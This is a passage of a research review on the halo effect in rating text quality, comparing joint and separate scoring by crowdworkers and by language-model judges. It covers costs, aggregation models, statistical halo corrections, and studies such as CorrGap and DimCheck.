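Requesters can also ask workers for evidence to support each score. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* recommends separate evidence for each criterion, along with separate sessions or specialist panels, but doesn't test these changes. A worker might, for example, have to mark the sentence that is out of place before giving a text a low score for organisation. This makes it harder to answer from a general impression, but it takes longer. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a detailed procedure for checking factual accuracy that produced high agreement but took 20 to 30 minutes per 300-word text and cost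 about $30, as much as 600 of Ito and Kashima's joint tasks.

### What separate rating costs

These are the totals for all the ratings that Ito and Kashima planned to collect:

| | Separate rating | Joint rating |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 25,000 × $0.02 = $500 | 5,000 × $0.05 = $250 |
| 36 profiles | 18,000 × $0.02 = $360 | 3,600 × $0.05 = $180 |

Ito and Kashima may have paid slightly too little for joint ratings. They got all 100 separate ratings for each review but only 74 joint ones. The joint ratings they got would have cost $185 in total. To get the rest, they might have had to wait longer or pay more than five cents per joint rating.

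For longer texts, rating each criterion separately would cost well over twice as much as rating them together. If reading takes 30 seconds and each answer takes five, five separate tasks take 3.2 times as long as one joint task. If reading takes five minutes, they take 4.7 times as long. At a fair hourly wage, the cost would increase by about the same ratio.

A compromise is to use a separate task only for the criterion most likely to affect the other scores. If a joint task costs one cent per criterion and a single-criterion task costs two cents, scoring spelling separately and the other four criteria together costs six cents, compared with five for rating all five jointly and ten for rating each separately. However, workers who score the other four would still see the spelling mistakes.

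### When to buy more joint ratings instead

At Ito and Kashima's prices, the budget for n separate ratings on each criterion buys 2n joint ratings, in which a worker scores all the criteria together. If each worker's impression of a text is independent of the other workers', joint ratings are the better buy, because there are twice as many scores per criterion to average.

Joint rating has an even greater advantage for comparing two criteria, because each worker's impression cancels out of the gap between them. In the worked example, where impressions have a variance of 0.6 and errors a variance of 0.2, the estimated gap has an error variance of 1.6/n with separate rating. With twice as many joint ratings, it is 0.2/n, one eighth as large.

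Separate rating becomes worthwhile if joint rating causes an error that all workers share. Suppose it shifts a text's organisation score by b points, and separate rating removes this shift completely. If one rating has a random error variance of v, the expected squared errors are:

- separate rating: v/n
- joint rating: b² + v/(2n)

Separate rating is more accurate when n is greater than v/(2b²). With v = 1, which is roughly right for a five-point scale, the break-even points are as follows:

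| Shared shift in joint rating | Separate ratings per criterion | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 50 | $5.00 |
| 0.2 points | 12.5 | $1.25 |
| 0.3 points | 5.6 | $0.56 |
| 0.5 points | 2 | $0.20 |

A project that can afford only five separate ratings per criterion should collect ten joint ratings instead, unless it expects a shared shift of more than about 0.3 points. A project with a large budget has more reason to separate the criteria.

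This calculation assumes that workers are equally careful in both kinds of task. Among Lai and colleagues' essay raters, one separate rating had an average reliability of about .51, and two joint ratings together would have had about .62, so joint rating is better value. But in Novikova and colleagues' RankME tasks, one separate rating of quality had a reliability of .68, compared with about .18 for two joint ratings. In a case like that, separate rating is clearly better value, even without a shared shift.

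A small pilot using both separate and joint rating would show which case applies. For twenty texts with ten ratings per criterion, separate rating would cost $20 and joint rating $10.

### The four aggregation models

Ito and Kashima also tried to correct joint ratings after collecting them. They built four statistical models that combine several workers' scores into estimates of each text's quality. All four treat a score as a draw from a normal distribution, even though real scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

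In the baseline model, the distribution for worker j's score of text i on criterion m has

- mean: tᵢ + qᵢₘ + bⱼ + cₘ
- variance: rᵢₘ + wⱼₘ

The text's general quality is t, and q is how far its quality on one criterion lies above or below t. A well-written but disorganised review has a positive q for style and a negative q for organisation. The worker's usual generosity is b, and c allows for criteria on which everyone tends to score high or low. The variance r is larger for texts that are hard to judge on a criterion, and w is larger for workers who score that criterion erratically.

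The three other models change the baseline as follows:

- **Impression model.** The worker's impression of the text, μᵢⱼ, replaces tᵢ + bⱼ in the mean. It is itself a draw from a normal distribution with mean tᵢ + bⱼ and variance 1.
- **Shared-variance model.** The variance becomes rᵢ + wⱼ, so it no longer depends on the criterion. The reasoning is that a worker who scores everything together will be about equally variable on every criterion.
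- **Combined model.** The mean uses the impression, and the variance is shared.

The impression term changes how much one worker's scores count. Suppose a worker gives a review 4 on all five criteria, and each score has a variance of 1. The baseline treats these as five independent pieces of evidence, so their average has a variance of 0.2 around the text's general quality (setting aside differences between criteria). The impression term raises this variance to 1.2, because a single favourable impression could have produced all five scores. Together, the five scores therefore count for slightly less than one score does in the baseline.

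The assumed variance of 1 for impressions looks too high. In the joint ratings of reviews, the total variance of a worker's scores on one criterion across texts was only 0.744, and that includes real differences in quality and random error as well as impressions.

### How well the models worked

Ito and Kashima tested the models on joint ratings from five to ten workers and compared the estimates with the averages of 100 separate ratings. They repeated each test 20 times, each time sampling new workers from the 19 who had rated every review jointly or the 23 who had rated every profile jointly. The Spearman correlations with ten workers are below.

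| Reviews | Baseline | Impression | Shared variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | .314 | .537 | .037 | .602 |
| Coherence | .078 | .393 | .204 | .523 |
| Organisation | .135 | .352 | .086 | .246 |
| Writing style | .432 | .668 | .632 | .619 |
| Readability | .508 | .713 | .535 | .633 |
| Overall criterion | .275 | .391 | .286 | .330 |

| Profiles | Baseline | Impression | Shared variance | Combined |
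|---|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | .736 | .716 | .816 | .822 |
| Coherence | .685 | .814 | .805 | .644 |
| Organisation | .545 | .701 | .673 | .747 |
| Writing style | .461 | .601 | .575 | .458 |
| Readability | .548 | .520 | .518 | .549 |
| Overall criterion | .582 | .631 | .618 | .382 |

On both the reviews and the profiles, the combined model estimated general quality better than the baseline did for every number of workers, except with six workers on the profiles. It was much less dependable for single criteria. With seven workers on the reviews, it did worse than the baseline on all five criteria, and on the profiles it beat the baseline in only 10 of 30 single-criterion comparisons.

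Using the impression term alone was safer for single criteria. It beat the baseline in 26 of 30 comparisons for the reviews and 17 of 30 for the profiles. Ito and Kashima suggest that the models perform poorly because they ignore relationships between particular criteria, and propose grouping related criteria.

The models also have many unknowns to estimate. With ten workers and 50 reviews, the data contain 2,500 scores. The baseline has 615 unknowns, and the impression model has 1,115, including a separate impression for each pair of worker and text. Some of these estimates will be poor.

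Ito and Kashima didn't compare the models with a plain average of the joint scores, which is the biggest gap in the test. Because every sampled worker had rated every text on every criterion, the baseline and the impression model would both rank texts on general quality exactly as a plain average does if all the variances were equal. The large difference between the two models must therefore come from the unequal weights that the variances create, or from difficulty in finding the best estimates.

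The baseline's correlation for the general quality of reviews fell from .641 with seven workers to .314 with ten. More workers should normally help, so the drop suggests that something did go wrong with the baseline. The combined model may mostly be correcting problems that a plain average would never have had. Until someone compares these models with a plain average, there is little reason to choose them over averaging.

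The averages of separate ratings are also an imperfect standard of comparison, because they contain any halo effect that all workers share in both kinds of task. A model that removed this effect would look less accurate.

### Removing the overall rating

An older correction uses the overall rating as a measure of halo. In 1980, Frank Landy and three co-authors proposed removing a general-impression rating statistically from the specific ratings. For texts, this means predicting each organisation score from the same worker's overall score and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The correlation that remains between two criteria, x and y, after removing the overall rating z is the partial correlation:

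(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Kevin Murphy argued in *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) that correcting for halo statistically inevitably removes some true differences too. The method treats any correlation between a specific quality and the overall rating as error, but some of that correlation is real, because a well-organised text is better than a poorly organised one, other things being equal.

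The worked example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the true correlation between style and organisation is .50, and the overall rating is the sum of three things: the average of the text's true style and organisation, the worker's impression, and an independent error with a variance of 0.2.

| | Observed correlation | After removing the overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| With halo (impression variance 0.6) | .61 | −.12 |
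| Without halo | .42 | −.15 |

The correction turns a positive correlation into a negative one even when there was no halo, so a researcher who trusted it would conclude that texts with better style tend to be slightly worse organised.

Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied to Murphy and two other critics in *Statistical control of halo*. But *Control of Halo Error* (1985) raises the objection again and proposes treating halo as a suppressor variable in a multiple regression. A suppressor improves a prediction by accounting for irrelevant variation in another predictor. With texts, a researcher could use both workers' organisation scores and their overall scores to predict experts' organisation scores. The regression would give the overall scores a negative weight if they mostly carried halo, and a positive weight if they carried useful information about organisation.

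With the regression, researchers can estimate how much of the overall rating to remove instead of assuming that all of it is error. They need expert scores for a sample of the texts, and the weights may not suit a different kind of text or group of workers.

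## Do language models used as raters show the same effect?

Language models show a similar effect when they score texts. In a test of six cheap models, scores for different criteria were more alike when one prompt covered all the criteria than when each criterion had its own prompt. Models also confuse criteria when a prompt covers only one, so separate prompts don't fully solve the problem. It is unclear whether models show a stronger halo effect than people do.

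LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score texts, now do much of the scoring that crowdworkers used to do.

### One call or several

An LLM judge can rate several qualities together in one call or separately in several calls. Using one call is common. For example, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a prompt that asks for scores on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness in a single reply.

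Separate calls cost little compared with crowdsourcing. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 calls, or roughly 0.4 cents each, while Ito and Kashima paid five cents for one joint rating. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the models write about every criterion either way.

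Separate calls also isolate each criterion better than separate crowdsourcing tasks do. A returning worker might carry over an earlier score, but a model can't unless the software includes the earlier call in the new prompt.

### Scores in a single reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. When a model rates several criteria in one reply, its score for the first is therefore part of the input for the second.

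In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score the SummEval news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, compared with .315 for human scores. Some of this gap may be because the human raters gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to have low correlations.

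In a second, more direct experiment, they put coherence in each of the four positions among the criteria and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with experts' scores. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when it came second, .359 when it came third and .368 when it came last. Scoring other criteria first therefore seems to reduce agreement slightly.

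*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked LLM judges which response they preferred overall and on each of five criteria, including style, correctness and safety. The style results correlated perfectly with the overall results. The correlation appears to be between totals for whole models, so it can't show whether style influenced the overall preference or the other way round.

### Altered texts

Researchers have also tested LLM judges by altering one quality of a text and seeing which scores change. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 short texts and damaged each in 18 ways. They then had GPT-3.5 score the originals and the damaged versions on 11 criteria, one at a time. The table shows how many points the average score fell.

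| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | Informativeness | Absence of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

The conflicting fact lowered the grammar score almost as much as the score for avoiding contradictions, even though a summary can get a fact wrong and still be perfectly grammatical. Spelling mistakes also lowered scores for unrelated qualities, but by less. Both results fit the salient criterion account, in which one noticeable fault affects the other scores. The reordered sentences provide little evidence about halo, because even the coherence score barely changed.

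These results can't come from anchoring on an earlier score, since each prompt asked for only one score. Hu and colleagues also tried prompts that named no criterion, and the damage changed the scores in much the same way. This suggests the model has a default way of judging texts that the named criterion only partly changes. GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged.

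Forty human annotators judged which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When they were given detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. This supports the design of the test, but it doesn't show that people scoring the same texts would avoid the halo effect.

### Halving the halo with separate calls

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 is the best direct comparison of scoring all criteria in one call with scoring each in a separate call. It covers 12 judges and 2,377 school essays. Of these essays, 1,400 were in English and 977 were practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian exam with five criteria. After the main study, the six cheapest judges rescored 125 of the ENEM essays with a separate call for each criterion. Median residual halo (the correlation between criteria that remains after fitting a Rasch model) fell from .31 to .16, with decreases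 for five of the six judges.

The improvement might be smaller for better models, because the six cheap judges in the main study started with more halo. Their median residual halo was about .31, compared with about .21 for the other six judges.

Random variation could also explain part of the fall. The judges ran with a setting that adds some randomness to each reply, and scoring each criterion in a separate call makes that randomness independent across criteria. The scores became more distinct, but Sunkavalli doesn't report whether they agreed better with human scores, so we don't know if they also became more accurate.

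### Models and trained raters

Sunkavalli planned in advance to test whether the judges showed more halo than trained people, with a difference of more than .10 as the criterion. The judges' residual halo averaged .264 on the ENEM essays, and trained raters' averaged .148 on two sets of English essays, so the difference exceeded the criterion by only .016. The comparison was also poor, because the essays, languages and scoring guides all differed. Even the two sets of human ratings differed widely, with residual halo of .00 to .07 in one and .26 in the other.

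After a reviewer raised this problem, Sunkavalli had 11 judges score the same English essays with the same criteria as the human raters. The result reversed:

| | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Second set of essays | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No language model judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question open, partly because the check came after the first result was known.

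The check may also favour the language models, because they made up 11 of the 13 raters in the Rasch analysis. If most of them share an impression of an essay, the analysis counts it as part of the essay's quality, and it disappears from their residuals. An impression that only the two human raters share mostly remains in the human residuals.

Shared impressions among language models are a realistic concern. Rao and Callison-Burch found that automatic judges agreed more with each other than with the human scores across seven sets of texts scored on graded scales. A fairer test of the halo effect would use equal numbers of people and models.

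The human scores for the ENEM essays have a residual halo of .48, higher than that of all but one of the 12 judges. But those scores come from essay-correction websites that don't identify the raters, and differences in the raters' severity would also raise the figure.

### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi measure halo in LLM judges by looking at where the judges make mistakes. Suppose human raters give two summaries a 3 for relevance. One is average in every other respect, and the other is beautifully written. If good writing raises a judge's relevance scores, the judge will score the first summary about right but overrate the second. Its errors should therefore be larger on texts that are much better on some criteria than on others.

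Their measure, CorrGap, works as follows for a single criterion such as relevance:

1. Find each text's percentile for relevance and its average percentile on the other criteria, using human scores.
2. Among texts with the same human relevance score, put the half with the largest differences between those percentiles in a divergent group and the rest in a similar group.
3. Calculate the correlation between the judge's relevance scores and the human ones in each group. CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations.

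Splitting the texts within each relevance score gives both groups the same spread of human scores, so a difference in spread can't cause the gap.

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models on news summaries, conversations, stories and review summaries. Each prompt asked about one criterion. Every model had a statistically significant CorrGap on some criteria, and larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 mini had the best overall results, but its CorrGap still averaged .203 on the news summaries and .150 across all four kinds of text.

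Even an unbiased judge can have a CorrGap above 0, because human scores contain random errors. An error on one criterion makes a text look more uneven than it is, so the divergent group has more of these errors, which lower the correlation there. If human scores have a reliability of .67 and two criteria truly correlate at .50, a judge that measured the first criterion perfectly would have a CorrGap of roughly .06.

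Li and Chaturvedi report results for both ordinary LLM judges and FactScore, which checks a summary's consistency by splitting it into small claims and counting how many the source supports. The quality of the writing should therefore hardly affect FactScore's ratings. Its CorrGap was .050 to .059, depending on the model used, and was not significant. Ordinary LLM judges had CorrGaps of .120 to .224 on the same criterion, and random errors in the human scores are unlikely to explain values that high.

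### Deleting irrelevant reasoning

Many LLM judges write a short analysis before they give a score, and the analysis often discusses qualities other than the one being rated. In one of Li and Chaturvedi's examples, a model asked only about relevance wrote that the summary was "somewhat disjointed and lacks a clear narrative flow", which is a criticism of its coherence. Asking about one criterion at a time doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads the whole text.

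Their remedy, DimCheck, has a language model delete the parts of the analysis that concern other criteria. The judge then gives a new score based on the text and the edited analysis. The table shows the average CorrGap for this method and three others:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | .183 | .161 | .164 |
| One criterion per call, with an instruction to ignore the others | .186 | .163 | .161 |
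| All criteria in one call | .189 | .152 | .205 |
| One criterion per call, with DimCheck | .164 | .142 | .139 |

DimCheck reduced CorrGap by 10 to 15%, so most of the dependence remained. Average agreement with human scores stayed about the same, though it rose by .009 to .014 on the divergent texts. The method edited 56 to 84% of the analyses but changed only 8 to 10% of the scores, so the written analysis may be more a result of the halo than its cause. Editing the analyses of the news summaries took about two hours with the Llama model, compared with 20 minutes for the original scoring, but a smaller model trained for the job edited them in 20 minutes.

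The instruction to ignore other criteria made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues also found only slight and unstable improvements from similar instructions. Jansen and colleagues had better results with teachers, whose bias fell after they learned about the effect of spelling.

Separate calls clearly helped only Qwen here, whereas they halved residual halo in Sunkavalli's test. Residual halo falls whenever a judge's errors on different criteria become less alike, but CorrGap falls only if the judge becomes relatively more accurate on uneven texts. The prompts also differed, since Sunkavalli's judges gave scores without an analysis, while Li and Chaturvedi's wrote one first, even when they scored all the criteria together.

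### Does judging one criterion at a time improve accuracy?

In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had three fast, fairly cheap models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judge nine sets of texts both ways. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracy against human scores was within five percentage points of each other, and seven comparisons were inconclusive.

The other four results were split evenly between gains and losses. On essays by learners of English, judging all the criteria together raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2 responses.

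The gains on the essays may have little to do with telling criteria apart. Luna scored the essays 1.28 levels too low on average when it judged one criterion at a time, and 1.05 levels too low when it judged the criteria together. With joint judging, its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% for syntax but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion. This could happen if joint judging pulled the scores for different criteria closer together, improving accuracy where Luna had been too harsh and reducing it where Luna had been about right. Rao and Callison-Burch don't report correlations between criteria, so this is only a guess.

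Switching methods changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. But repeating the same joint call on a sample of the texts changed 14%, 7% and 12% of their verdicts, respectively, so much of the difference was ordinary inconsistency.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call also has mixed results when the aim is one overall score. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, compared a direct overall score with one built from these separate calls. With GPT-4o mini, separate calls raised agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) from .46 to .56 for essays but lowered it from .33 to .09 for summaries.

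*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that language models agreed better with human raters on a single overall score than on separate criteria. For separate criteria, short keyword descriptions usually worked better than long ones, perhaps because several long descriptions in one prompt interfere with each other.

### Is the mechanism the same as in people?

Anchoring on an earlier score is the easiest mechanism to compare. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a random earlier score to the prompt, always below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a note that the text was a revision. Seven of eight models then gave lower scores. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71. In a smaller test, neither a warning to disregard the added information nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the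 effect.

But halo between criteria should depend on whether the earlier score was high or low. In a few cases they examined closely, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that adding an earlier score mattered much more than its exact value. The models may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text had problems. The experiment also used an earlier score for the text as a whole, so it doesn't show how much a score for style affects a score for organisation.

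Similar behaviour can have different causes. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found anchoring in several models but cautions that this doesn't mean they reproduce the mental process behind it in people. Some explanations for human halo clearly don't apply to models, such as hurrying through the form because one is paid per task.

Confusion between criteria is a more plausible explanation for the effect in both models and crowdworkers. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores depended mainly on a criterion's name and hardly at all on how fully the prompt defined it. A crowdworker who skims the definitions would behave similarly. Models may also have learned the halo effect from human reviews and ratings in their training data, where praise for one quality often comes with praise for another. None of these studies tests that idea.

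### Human scores as the standard

Researchers usually test LLM judges against human scores, which may themselves contain halo. As with other automatic metrics, a judge that measures organisation perfectly may correlate at only .71 with human organisation scores that also reflect style. A judge that copies the human halo would correlate at 1, so picking the judge that agrees better with humans would mean picking the one with the halo.

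CorrGap has the same weakness. The perfect judge would disagree with the human scores most on uneven texts, where halo changed those scores most, and would get a CorrGap above 0. The judge that copies the human halo would agree perfectly with the human scores in both groups and get a CorrGap of 0. Li and Chaturvedi's check on annotator agreement can't rule this out, because it doesn't detect any halo the annotators share.

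Two kinds of experiment can test a model for halo without treating human scores as correct. One compares the scores a model gives when it rates all the qualities in one call with those it gives when it rates each quality in a separate call. The other damages one quality of a text and checks whether the model's scores for the other qualities change. No study seems to have combined the two by giving the same damaged texts to current models and to crowdworkers, under both joint and separate rating. Such a study would show directly whether models have more halo than crowdworkers.
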